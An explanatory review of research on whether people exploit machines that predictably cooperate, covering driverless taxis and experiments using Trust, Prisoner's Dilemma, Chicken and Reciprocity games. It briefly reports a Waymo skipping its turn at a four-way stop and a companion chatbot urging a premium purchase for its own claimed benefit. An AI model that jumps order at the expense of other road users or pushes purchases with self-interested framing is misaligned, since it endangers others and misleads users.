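# How people treat machines that yield: exploitation of predictable cooperation and judgments of fairness

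## What counts as exploiting a machine that yields

Some machines give way to people so reliably that people can plan on it. A driverless taxi brakes for a car that pulls out in front of it. A software agent in a laboratory game may cooperate on every move, whatever the other player does. Economists, psychologists and traffic researchers study whether people who know this take more from such a machine than they would from another person, and how fair they think that is.

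At an American junction where every road has a stop sign, the car that arrives first goes first. Riley Rojas of Austin, Texas, whose TikTok video is the subject of InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, ignores this order when the other car is a Waymo, a driverless taxi. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she says. If a person were driving the other car, she would have to wonder whether the driver had seen her and would let her through.

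A car like that is a *yielding machine*, meaning one that gives way or cooperates regardless, or almost regardless, of what the other party does, and that people know behaves this way. Drivers have no reason to count on the car waiting if they haven't noticed that it always does. Once they do expect it to wait, a software update that changes its behavior puts a driver who pulls out in danger. A machine's makers choose how readily it yields and can change this later. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes how Waymos in San Francisco used to hang back at stop signs and let other cars in, until the company set out to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One Waymo at a four-way stop moved off alongside the car next to it to avoid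 waiting its turn.

A machine that cooperates whatever the other party does cooperates *unconditionally*. *Conditional* cooperation means cooperating only with those who cooperate or are expected to. Drivers at the four-way stop cooperate conditionally, each giving up a turn because the others will give up theirs. An unconditional cooperator would give up its turn to anyone, including drivers who never give up theirs. Neither term assumes that the machine means well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) defines cooperation as action that supports a joint outcome, and adds that the word does not imply that people and machines share the same motives.

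*Exploitation* is acting selfishly towards a partner while expecting or knowing that the partner cooperates. A driver who refuses to let a Waymo in because she thinks it will hesitate and block her also puts herself first, but she is acting out of distrust and so isn't exploiting it, even though a bystander filming the junction could not tell her behaviour from Rojas's.

Exploitation also differs from the *machine penalty*, the amount by which people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine than with a person, because the penalty includes every reason for cooperating less. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews experiments that found this penalty. Some used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In one of these, people gave 39% of the money to another person and 16% to a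 machine, a penalty of 23 percentage points. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) uses its title phrase more narrowly, for people's greater readiness to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative human. A driver who cuts off Waymos and human drivers equally readily is exploiting the Waymos, but does not show algorithm exploitation in this sense.

In moral philosophy, "exploitation" is usually an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, though it notes that we do not condemn a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence. *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity* also describes a neutral sense, in which to exploit something is to draw benefits from it. The definition above uses this neutral sense, since taking from a machine need not be wrong.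 Bonnefon and colleagues note that machines have no feelings, needs or desires, and Karpus and colleagues grant that exploiting a machine that cannot feel may often be rational. If the Waymo is empty, Rojas has taken a few seconds of a company's fleet time. A passenger in the back who is late for work would change the moral question but not the description of what Rojas did.

### The games behind the evidence

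Because it is hard to find out what a driver expected at a junction, most of the controlled evidence comes from economic games, in which people make choices for real money and researchers can ask them what they think their partner will do. Most of these games are *social dilemmas*, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Players *cooperate* when they choose the option that serves both of them, and *defect* when they choose the one that serves only themselves. The players do not see those words. In the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, they chose between two symbols and earned two US cents per point.

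| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect | Defector's gain against a sure cooperator | Cost to that cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player's choice) | 70, 70 | 100, 0 | no such outcome; the first player can end the game at 30, 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70, 70 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 | 30 | 50 |
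| Stag Hunt | 100, 100 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 | −50 (a loss) | 100 |

In the Trust game, the players move in turn. The first player can end the game at once, with 30 points each, or trust the second, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first. By the time the second player chooses, her partner has already cooperated, so a selfish choice can only be exploitation. The first player cannot exploit expected cooperation in this way, because if she expects the second to repay her trust, trusting also earns her the most. If she considers only money, trusting is worth the risk once the chance of repayment exceeds three in seven.

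The Prisoner's Dilemma has nearly the same payoffs, but both players choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the game with two cars approaching each other on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. If both slow down, they pass each other safely. If one driver expects the other to slow down, she can push on and force him to brake. If both push on, both have to stop, and passing takes longer than if both had slowed down.

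In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst outcome for a player is to cooperate alone and get nothing, while mutual defection still gives each player 30. In Chicken, the worst outcome is mutual defection, which leaves both players with nothing, while a player who gives way alone gets 20. Two drivers meeting at a junction are in a situation like Chicken, because they collide if neither gives way.

Karpus and colleagues included the Stag Hunt game to test a rival explanation, that people simply want to beat machines. Defecting pays 50 whatever the partner does. Cooperating pays 100 if the partner cooperates too, and nothing otherwise. A player who expects her partner to cooperate would therefore defect only if she cared more about finishing ahead, 50 to 0, than about earning the most she could.

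In the Trust game, the first player may trust out of self-interest, since 70 beats 30, and the second player might reason that she owes nothing in return. Karpus and colleagues designed another game, Reciprocity, to rule out this reasoning. Player one can stop at once or carry on. If she carries on, player two can stop or hand the last choice back to her. Handing it back is risky and cannot earn player two more than stopping would. Player one then either splits the prize, at two stars each, or takes all four stars, each worth 50 cents. Because player one reached this choice by counting on player two's kindness and receiving it, Karpus and colleagues call taking all four stars "a pure act of exploitation".

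Two other games measure sharing, one under threat of refusal and the other in a group. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the split or refuses it and leaves both with nothing. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pool that benefits everyone.

Researchers also choose how often the same two players meet. In a *one-shot* game they meet once, so neither can retaliate later. In a *repeated* game they meet many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices. Some studies use both forms, such as *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), which used the Prisoner's Dilemma.

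### When defecting pays

Chicken shows most clearly why it matters that a machine is predictable. Suppose the partner gives way with probability *p*. A player who cooperates earns 70 if the partner also gives way and 20 if not:

70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p*

A player who defects earns 100 if the partner gives way and nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff is 100*p*, where *p* is the probability that the partner gives way. Defecting has a higher expected payoff than cooperating when 100*p* is greater than 20 + 50*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.4.

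Against a partner who gives way one time in five, cooperating earns 30 points on average and defecting earns 20, so a selfish player gives way too. At *p* = 0.4, the two choices earn the same. Above that, defecting earns more, and its advantage grows as the partner gives way more often. Against a machine that always yields (*p* = 1), defecting earns 100 points instead of 70. The player gains 30 points but the partner loses 50, dropping from 70 to 20, so together they earn 20 points less than if both had given way.

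The threshold is low, and both machines and people can be well past it without yielding every time. About seven in ten of the human players in the Chicken experiment cooperated with each other, even though defecting at that rate earned about 15 points more on average. Money alone does not explain that restraint, and the experiments test whether it is weaker towards a machine. Karpus and colleagues mention guilt and other drivers' angry looks among the things that may keep people cooperative in traffic, and a self-driving car cannot give angry looks. The machine partners in their experiments were not fully yielding, because the researchers had them imitate the choices of human players.

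The same calculation gives a different result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating earns 70*p* and defecting earns 30 + 70*p*, a gap of 30 points at every value of *p*. A more predictable partner does not make defecting more profitable, but it does remove a reason for defecting other than greed. People who defect on a stranger may be afraid of cooperating alone and earning nothing. When the partner is certain to cooperate, they have no such fear and defect only for the extra 30 points.

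In Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player who is certain that their partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. Cooperating earns an average of 100*p* points, where *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, while defecting earns 50. Cooperating therefore earns more once *p* exceeds one half, and earns 50 points more when the partner is certain to cooperate. Similarly, a worker carrying a heavy crate with a robot that never lets go has no reason to drop their end. Reliable cooperation invites abuse when one side can gain by pushing while the other gives way, so a designer has to know whether the machine will be in that situation.

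All these sums are for a single meeting. Over repeated meetings, the difference between conditional and unconditional cooperation becomes very large. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a machine that always cooperates, a player who defects every time earns 1,000 points, and one who cooperates every time earns 700. Against a machine that cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move, constant defection earns 370 points (100 in the first round and 30 in each of the other nine), while constant cooperation still earns 700. Both machines are perfectly predictable, but only the first is a yielding machine, because its behaviour does not depend on how anyone has treated it.

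### Three judgments of fairness

*Perceived fairness* is how fair people say an act or a division in these games is, as distinct from how they behave. The question "was that fair?" can be about the division of the money, the person's own conduct, or the machine's conduct, and people may answer differently for each.

A second player in the Trust game who keeps all 100 points after a machine trusted her may call the division unequal but not unfair, since it is not obvious that a machine can be short-changed. Bonnefon and colleagues compare the situation to splitting money with a tree, where one would want to know what the tree's share was for. She may think she did nothing wrong, or she may feel that taking everything from a partner who had trusted her was shabby, whoever the partner was. She may also think highly of the machine's conduct, because it took a risk on her and did her no harm.

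The judgments can also differ in the other direction. A person who receives a low offer from a machine in the ultimatum game might think the division clearly unfair but not blame the machine, reasoning that it only did what somebody programmed it to do.

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 participants play the Prisoner's Dilemma after exchanging messages with their partner, who was either a person or an openly identified software agent running on a language model. One version of the agent was instructed to help its human partner. It almost always cooperated and kept its promises, which makes it about as close to a yielding machine as a talking agent gets. Participants rated this agent fairer than people rated their human partners, but they cooperated with it less, so people can approve of a machine's conduct without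 treating it well. The rating measured only how participants judged the agent's conduct, so we don't know whether those who defected on it thought they had behaved fairly themselves.

Researchers have to measure that separately. They can ask people directly whether the act was unfair, or ask how guilty they feel, though someone may admit that an act was unfair and feel no guilt. They can also use *norm elicitation*, in which they pay people for correctly guessing how socially appropriate others will rate an act. The payment gives people a reason to report the norm they believe others hold, even if they have just broken it.

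## Testing whether people exploit the machine or distrust it

Distrust and exploitation both produce a machine penalty, but they call for different remedies. If people hold back because they expect machines to be selfish or unreliable, a maker can win them over by building a cooperative machine and advertising that it cooperates. If people expect cooperation and take advantage of it, the advertising makes the penalty worse.

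Economists have been matching people with computer players for more than five decades. March (2021), in *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, reviews over 90 of these experiments and concludes that people act more selfishly towards computers and often exploit them. An earlier version of the review, *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes public goods experiments in which people contributed about half as much when the other members of the group were computers. Economists designed those experiments to learn how much of people's generosity comes from misunderstanding the rules. The computers replayed choices that earlier participants had made, so contributions could not influence them, and players may have given less simply because no other person would benefit.

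In other studies that March covers, "exploit" means taking advantage of an opponent's weaknesses, as in chess. People played a zero-sum game against a program a hundred times or more and learned to spot its weaknesses. March notes that few of the studies set out to compare how people treat human and computer partners.

### Recording predictions as well as choices

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments based on that comparison in 2019 and 2020 to test two explanations of the machine penalty. People might expect an AI to cooperate less than a person would, and protect themselves. Or they might expect just as much cooperation from the AI but be more willing to take advantage of it. These explanations could both be true. To tell them apart, the researchers recorded each player's choice and asked what she expected her partner to choose.

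In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two answers combine in four ways. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), who later reused the method in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, attach a motive to each combination. A player who cooperates and expects cooperation wants the mutual benefit. A player who defects but expects cooperation is exploiting her partner. A player who defects and expects defection may also be selfish, or may only be protecting herself. A player who cooperates but expects defection is either acting on principle or making a mistake.

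Karpus and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Of the 5,618 people who logged in, 1,975 finished. Another 2,713 failed a comprehension test, which gave them two attempts to work out what each side would earn in two hypothetical outcomes of the game. Most of the rest gave up or never found a partner. Each player who finished received 50 cents, plus up to $2 depending on the outcome of the game, which they played only once.

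Some players read that their partner was another participant reading the same instructions. The rest read that it was "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". They also read that its developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are, so that it knew, for example, how many points each side could earn.

These descriptions were true. For each game, the researchers first measured how often people in the human pairs cooperated, then had the AI cooperate with the same probability in the same role. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, the AI cooperated 49% of the time. The instructions did not include these rates. Players facing the AI had to wait two or ten seconds for it to "connect", because people in the human pairs often had to wait for each other.

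The researchers paid players for their choices but not for correct predictions. If they had paid for both, a player could have hedged by cooperating and betting that her partner would defect. Half the players predicted first and half chose first, and the order did not affect how often they cooperated. Second players in Trust always predicted first, before they learned whether their partner had trusted them.

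### What players expected and what they did

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human / an AI | Expected cooperation from a human / an AI | Cooperated, among those expecting cooperation, with a human / an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% / 78% | 56% / 55% | 91% / 86% |
| Trust, second player | 75% / 34% | 79% / 83% | 80% / 35% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% / 36% | 59% / 52% | 71% / 54% |
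| Chicken | 69% / 56% | 67% / 70% | 73% / 57% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% / 80% | 78% / 79% | 98% / 91% |

The Trust game gives the clearest result, and its first players' choices help check whether distrust explains it. Trusting was a risk for them, so distrust of machines should have made them trust the AI less often than they trusted a person. They trusted the AI about as often.

The second players had nothing to fear from their partner, who had already trusted them. Of those paired with a person, three quarters (55 of 73) repaid that trust, compared with a third (26 of 77) of those paired with an AI. They had not expected the AI to behave worse than a person. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish between responding to a partner's actions and feeling an obligation to reciprocate. The two roles in Trust fit this distinction, because first players relied on the AI as readily as on a person, but far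 fewer second players acted as if they owed it anything.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken the gaps were smaller, at about 13 percentage points each. People cooperated less with the AI in both games, which distrust alone does not explain. A player who expects her partner to defect does best to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but to give way in Chicken, so distrust should have reduced cooperation with the AI in the first game and increased it in the second.

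The published counts of choices and predictions also give the number of players in each of the four combinations.

| Expected / chose | Prisoner's Dilemma, human partner | Prisoner's Dilemma, AI partner | Chicken, human partner | Chicken, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation / cooperated | 42 | 28 | 51 | 40 |
| Cooperation / defected (exploitation) | 17 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| Defection / defected | 34 | 41 | 13 | 14 |
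| Defection / cooperated | 7 | 8 | 21 | 16 |
| All players | 100 | 101 | 104 | 100 |

In Chicken, 44 players defected on the AI and 32 on a person. Exploitation accounts for 11 of the 12 extra defections. The results are more mixed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 65 players defected on the AI and 51 on a person. Of the 14 extra defectors, seven expected the AI to cooperate and seven expected it to defect. Predicted cooperation was also seven points lower for the AI in this game. The sample is too small to distinguish that gap from no gap, or to rule out some distrust.

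Unpaid predictions have another weakness. Someone who defects on a person in the Prisoner's Dilemma may prefer to think, or at least say, that the other player would have done the same. If people make that excuse less often when the partner is an AI, researchers will count some exploitation of humans as distrust, and the difference in how much people exploit the two partners will look bigger than it is. The Trust game avoids this problem because the second player has already seen her partner cooperate, so she can't claim that he would have defected.

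Sorting players this way can also reveal exploitation that doesn't show up in cooperation rates. Bazazi and colleagues had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled by gender and as human or AI. Players cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AI partners 47.8% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. But exploitation made up 41% of defections against AI partners and 30% of those against humans, or about 21% and 15% of all choices. Defections by players who expected their partner to defect were less common with AI partners (31% of all choices) than with humans (35%), which largely offset the difference in exploitation.

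Some of that extra exploitation could arise because players more often expected the AI to cooperate, which gave them more chances to exploit it. The last column of the first table avoids this problem by comparing only players who expected their partner to cooperate.

### A wish to win, or a dislike of outsiders

In Stag Hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than her partner but less than she would have by cooperating. People who mainly want to beat machines should therefore defect more often with the AI than with a person. The cooperation rate was 86% with a person and 80% with the AI, a difference well within chance. Karpus and colleagues conclude that a wish to outdo the machine can't be the main reason for the results in the other games.

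Their argument is convincing for Trust, where the gap is 42 points, compared with six in Stag Hunt. It is weaker for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. With about 100 players in each group, a 13-point gap and a six-point gap could both come from the same underlying effect. In Stag Hunt, too, players who expected cooperation were slightly less likely to cooperate with the AI than with a person, and the statistical evidence for this drop is nearly as strong as for the drops in the other two games. Karpus and colleagues attribute it to players being less confident in their predictions about the AI. There isn't much to explain, since only seven players defected on an AI they expected to cooperate, compared with two who did so to a person, but one or two of the seven may well have wanted to win.

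The results don't resemble ordinary bias against outsiders either. In earlier research with similar games, people cooperated less with members of other groups because they expected less cooperation from them. Here people expected about the same cooperation from humans and machines but treated them differently. Karpus and colleagues caution that people can hold equal expectations for different reasons. They may expect a human to cooperate because of human psychology, and a machine because somebody built it to be reliable.

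People do not always expect this much of machines. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had groups of six people contribute money towards a common target over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. In other groups, software agents replaced some of the people, and participants wrongly believed that the agents would contribute less than people. Karpus and colleagues found that people expect as much of machines as of humans in two-player games, but a designer can't assume this is true for every machine.

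Why people feel freer to exploit a machine is harder to explain. They may dislike unequal outcomes between humans but not mind them when the partner is a machine. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people cooperate when they see both sides giving something up. A person who cooperates has presumably weighed her own interest against the other player's and set some of it aside. Most people picture a machine as pursuing the objective it was given without sacrificing anything, so they see no sacrifice to reciprocate.

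Players' written reasons give this idea some support. People who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with a person more often mentioned mutual benefit. Motives may therefore differ even where cooperation rates match, as they do for the first players in Trust.

### The Reciprocity game, move by move

The Reciprocity game, which 326 people played, removes the excuse that the partner trusted only out of self-interest.

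Carrying on at the first move makes sense only if player one expects player two to be kind to her, so her move shows what she expects without the researchers asking. Among first players, 86% carried on with a human partner and 91% with an AI.

At the second move, 55% of the human second players risked handing the last decision back, which a purely selfish player would never do. The AI again did so at the same rate.

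At the third move, player one either splits the $2 prize evenly or keeps all of it. Of the 49 players whose human partner had handed back the decision, 21 (43%) split the prize, compared with 11 of the 51 (22%) whose AI partner had done so. Those who kept everything reported much less guilt when their partner was an AI.

Distrust can't explain the last choice, because the partner has no moves left. Most players (57%) also exploited a kind human, so the machine raised an already high rate, to 78%, rather than generally turning fair people into unfair ones. The AI's move also may not count as kindness in the same sense, since a human player two risked her own money, while the AI risked stars that, as far as the players knew, nobody would ever cash in.

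### Changing the description of the AI

In their first four experiments, Karpus and colleagues told players that the AI was being developed to weigh outcomes in a humanlike way, which might have affected how they treated it. In four further experiments, they changed the description and had 422 people play Trust and 214 play Chicken, all with an AI partner. About half read that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and the others read nothing about how the AI reasoned.

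Neither group expected the AI to cooperate less than a human would. In Trust, both groups were still keen to exploit it, even when the money it lost would have gone to an institution. So the result in Trust does not depend on one wording or on the AI's points being worthless to everyone.

In Chicken the effect weakened. More players gave way to the AI than in the original experiment, which the researchers attribute to somewhat less exploitation, more caution and a greater general willingness to cooperate. Caution matters in Chicken because giving way is the safe choice as well as the cooperative one. Participants played between May and September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have made people more careful and more considerate.

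Everyone in these four experiments faced an AI, so the only human pairs available for comparison were from 2019. If the pandemic made people more cooperative in general, they would have cooperated more with humans too, and the gap between human and AI partners could have been as wide in 2020 as before. The gap could also have vanished. Only a new group of human pairs, playing Chicken in the same months, could have shown which happened.

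### How strong the evidence is

Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests for most of their comparisons. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the *p*-value. The following table gives the one-tailed and two-tailed *p*-values for the main comparisons.

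| Comparison (human against AI) | One-tailed *p* | Two-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player (75% and 34%) | 0.00000016 | 0.0000003 |
| Reciprocity, last move (43% and 22%) | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Chicken (69% and 56%) | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (49% and 36%) | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| Stag Hunt (86% and 80%) | 0.139 | 0.28 |

The results for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma both narrowly miss significance on the stricter, two-sided test. The researchers had a reason to use a one-sided test, because both of their explanations predicted less cooperation with the AI. But they preregistered only the five later experiments, and these two were among the first four.

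In their 2025 paper on the United States and Japan, Karpus and colleagues restate two of the American results as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating with the AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 0.58 times the odds of cooperating with a person, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.01. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the interval barely includes it. For the second player in Trust, the ratio was 0.17, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.34, well below 1.

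A *p*-value of 0.051 is hardly different from one of 0.049, so the two weaker results, from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, still count as evidence of exploitation. If there were no real gap, two independent results of this size in the same direction would occur less than once in a hundred times. But the groups were too small to show how common exploitation is. If the true gap is 13 points, a comparison of 100 players with another 100 has only about an even chance of reaching two-tailed significance. The weaker replication in Chicken is also a reason to expect the true gap there to be smaller. The evidence that people exploit machines more than they exploit humans comes mainly from Trust, where the result held under three descriptions of the AI, with independent support from Reciprocity.

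In both of those games, the player knows that her partner has already cooperated. A driver at a four-way stop is in the same position once she sees that the Waymo has stopped. A driver who pulls out expecting it to stop is closer to a player in Chicken, for which there is less evidence.

The players were an unusual group. Nearly half of those who logged in failed a comprehension test, and in the Reciprocity experiment, which added a language test to catch bots, 70% failed. Those who remained understood the payoffs, which makes their choices easier to interpret, but they were also more attentive to the arithmetic than most people in a hurry. They all worked on Mechanical Turk, too. Karpus and colleagues cite evidence that workers there favour one another, so some of the extra generosity towards "another participant" may have been loyalty to a fellow worker rather than to a human being. Barreda-Tarrazona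 and colleagues later studied the question in a Spanish laboratory.

How people treat machines also varies by country, so the American experiments did not measure a fixed human response. When Karpus and colleagues repeated Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions, 66% of second players in Trust repaid a human and 56% repaid an AI, a difference that chance could explain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI.

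The stakes were small. A second player in Trust who kept everything gained 60 cents on top of the $1.40 she would have had otherwise, and her partner lost $1.40. Sixty cents is more than the fee for taking part, so players had some reason to care. But people may treat an extra 60 cents from a machine as part of a game, and these experiments don't show what they would do for a month's wages. The stakes in cutting in front of a car are perhaps similarly small, since it usually saves a driver a few seconds.

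The experiments also did not include an AI that was certain to yield. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". The surer a player is that her partner will give way in Chicken, the more she can expect to gain by defecting, so greater certainty could lead to more exploitation than these experiments found.

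Predictable cooperation could also affect people's sense of obligation. The second player in Trust might suppose that the AI had weighed its options and decided to trust her. A machine that trusts everybody has made no such decision, so she may feel she owes it even less. Or she may see it as defenceless and choose not to exploit it. The experiments can't show which would happen, because every AI in them could have refused to cooperate.

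These machines also couldn't be hurt by the result. Second players in Trust still took the AI's earnings when those earnings went to an institution, but an unnamed institution is a remote victim. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from taking money from a particular person whose interests the machine represents.

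## Finding out who loses when the machine is exploited

Outside the laboratory, most machines act for a person or company that bears the loss when the machine is exploited, even though taking money from a program may seem to hurt nobody. To test whether people hold back for the beneficiary's sake, researchers can vary who gets the machine's earnings and tell players who it is.

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviews the instructions of 160 earlier experiments. In 132 of them, the instructions gave no information about where the machine's earnings went. In 14 experiments players learned that the machine itself earned the money, and in five they learned that nobody did. The money went to a person with no part in the task in seven experiments, and to the program's author in only two.

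If the machine's earnings vanish, a player who takes everything harms no one, and a player who shares gives up money that no one receives. Any sharing that remains comes from confusion, habit, a wish to look good to the experimenter, or a feeling that the machine itself deserves something. Telling players that the machine keeps the money tests whether they see it as a party with interests of its own. Few people see it that way. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues cite, average agreement that machines need or desire money was 26 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 83 for humans. Average agreement was 65 for the statement that machines behave as if they desire money because someone programmed them that way.

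If the machine's money goes to the experimenter or an institution, as in one of the Trust experiments by Karpus and colleagues, someone loses when the machine is exploited, but players may not think that party needs the money. Sending the money to a particular person, such as another participant, is the closest test of ordinary exploitation, because the loser is then someone like the player and the only difference is the machine between them.

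### What a human beneficiary changes

Von Schenk and colleagues compared all these arrangements in one experiment. They recruited 1,198 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 899 of them made decisions, each playing one of two games with one kind of partner. In the dictator game, players chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one of which was better for themselves. In the reciprocity game, which had different rules from the one Karpus and colleagues used, the partner moved first and either took a fixed outcome or let the player choose between the two divisions. Letting the player choose was kind if the partner gave up a better outcome to do so, and unkind if the player would have been better off with the fixed outcome. The machines imitated human first movers, and one round in 30 counted for payment.

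| Partner, and who gets its earnings | Choices to share | Weight on the partner's earnings when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human, who keeps them | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine; another participant gets them | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine; its programmer gets them | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine; no information | 14.5% | about 0 |
| Machine, which keeps them | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Machine; nobody gets them | 9.4% | about 0 |

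The sharing rates combine both games. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in the dictator game alone, telling people that the recipient was another participant almost doubled sharing compared with giving them no information.

Sharing is about 21 percentage points lower with a machine whose earnings vanish than with a human partner. When the machine's earnings go to a person, sharing rises by 14 or 15 points, which closes roughly 70% of the gap. The remaining six points are the effect of putting a machine between the giver and the person who receives the money. This effect is less certain because it is small and each percentage is based on the choices of only about 150 people.

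The weights in the last column come from a model in which a player values a mix of her own earnings and her partner's:

utility = (1 − *w*) × own earnings + *w* × partner's earnings

The weight *w* depends on whether a player is ahead or behind, and on whether her partner has just treated her kindly or unkindly. A player who is ahead of another human has a weight of 0.35, which means she would give up about 53 pence to raise the other's earnings by a pound. She would give up about 31 pence for a machine that earns for a person, and almost nothing for the other machines. Players who are behind put almost no weight on anyone's earnings, human or machine.

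Kindness from a human partner added another 0.13 to the weight. Von Schenk and colleagues found no difference in this effect between humans and machines that earned money for humans. Kindness added nothing when no human earned the money or when players had no information.

The Trust game illustrates how much this could matter. Repaying the first player leaves both with 70 points, which is worth 70 to the second player whatever her weight *w*. Keeping everything is worth 100(1 − *w*), so she should repay if *w* is above 0.30. Towards a human who has just trusted her, the average weight is 0.35 + 0.13 = 0.48, so keeping everything is worth only 52 and she repays. If a machine's kindness on its programmer's behalf also adds 0.13, the weight is 0.38 and she still repays. Towards a machine that earns for nobody, the weight is at most 0.06, so keeping everything is worth at least 94 and she does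 not repay. Individuals vary widely around these averages, and about a third of the second players repaid the AI in the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, so the calculation gives only the direction of the effect.

It made no detectable difference whether the programmer or an uninvolved participant got the money. The programmer had a better claim, having done some work for it, but loyalty to the uninvolved participant, a fellow worker on Prolific, may have cancelled that advantage.

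The model also sorted players into types. It classed 11% of those facing a human as "spiteful", meaning that they strongly preferred to be ahead, compared with 55% of those facing a machine whose earnings went to nobody. The word is too strong for the second case, since lowering that machine's earnings takes nothing from anyone. When a person received the machine's earnings, the spiteful share was 15% or 21%, depending on who that person was.

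Whether a human loses seems to matter less to people's anger than to their generosity. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants in which people gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair humans. So people can blame a machine for treating them unfairly even if they don't act as though they could wrong it.

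### When players have to guess

Players who had no information about where the machine's money went shared about as little as those who knew the machine kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues later asked the uninformed players where they thought the money had gone. About 42% wrote that nobody received it, and 4% that it stayed with the experimenter.

The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play. Only 18% thought that nobody received the money, and 21% thought the experimenter kept it. Players, who stood to gain from believing that nobody lost, were more than twice as likely to believe it. Because they answered after playing, some may have adopted the belief afterwards as an excuse, but they could use the same excuse just as well the next time they played.

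Real machines can leave people guessing about who benefits. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. Replika, a companion app, encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT replied that it would not benefit personally, but did not explicitly mention that the money would go to OpenAI.

### Exploitation with a person behind the agent

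In *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* (2021), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues had people at Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, Spain, play the Prisoner's Dilemma both once and over a limited number of rounds. Their partners were either other people or an AI trained on earlier human sessions to mimic human choices. The researchers matched the sessions for gender composition, altruism and reasoning ability, so that one group would not simply be more generous than the other. They also made it most profitable for participants to state their predictions honestly, which Karpus and colleagues had not done.

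At the start of each task, players expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. But in the repeated games, they cooperated 60% to 80% of the time with humans and only 20% to 40% with the AI. Players gave a main reason for each decision, and these reasons were less often emotional with the AI. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues conclude that players lacked empathy with the machine and were not afraid of it.

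If people exploit machines because they lack empathy for them, they should do so less when a human bears the loss. In *Trust in humans and robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019) found that people invested similar amounts in humans and robots in a trust game, but their emotional reactions depended partly on whether the game affected another person.

In their 2025 working paper, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues had people play with an artificial agent that behaved like a human and acted on a human's behalf, so a player who defected on it was taking from a person. Players were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in the one-shot games, but less likely to in the repeated games. Combining players' choices with their predictions, the researchers found that those who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit the agent than a human partner.

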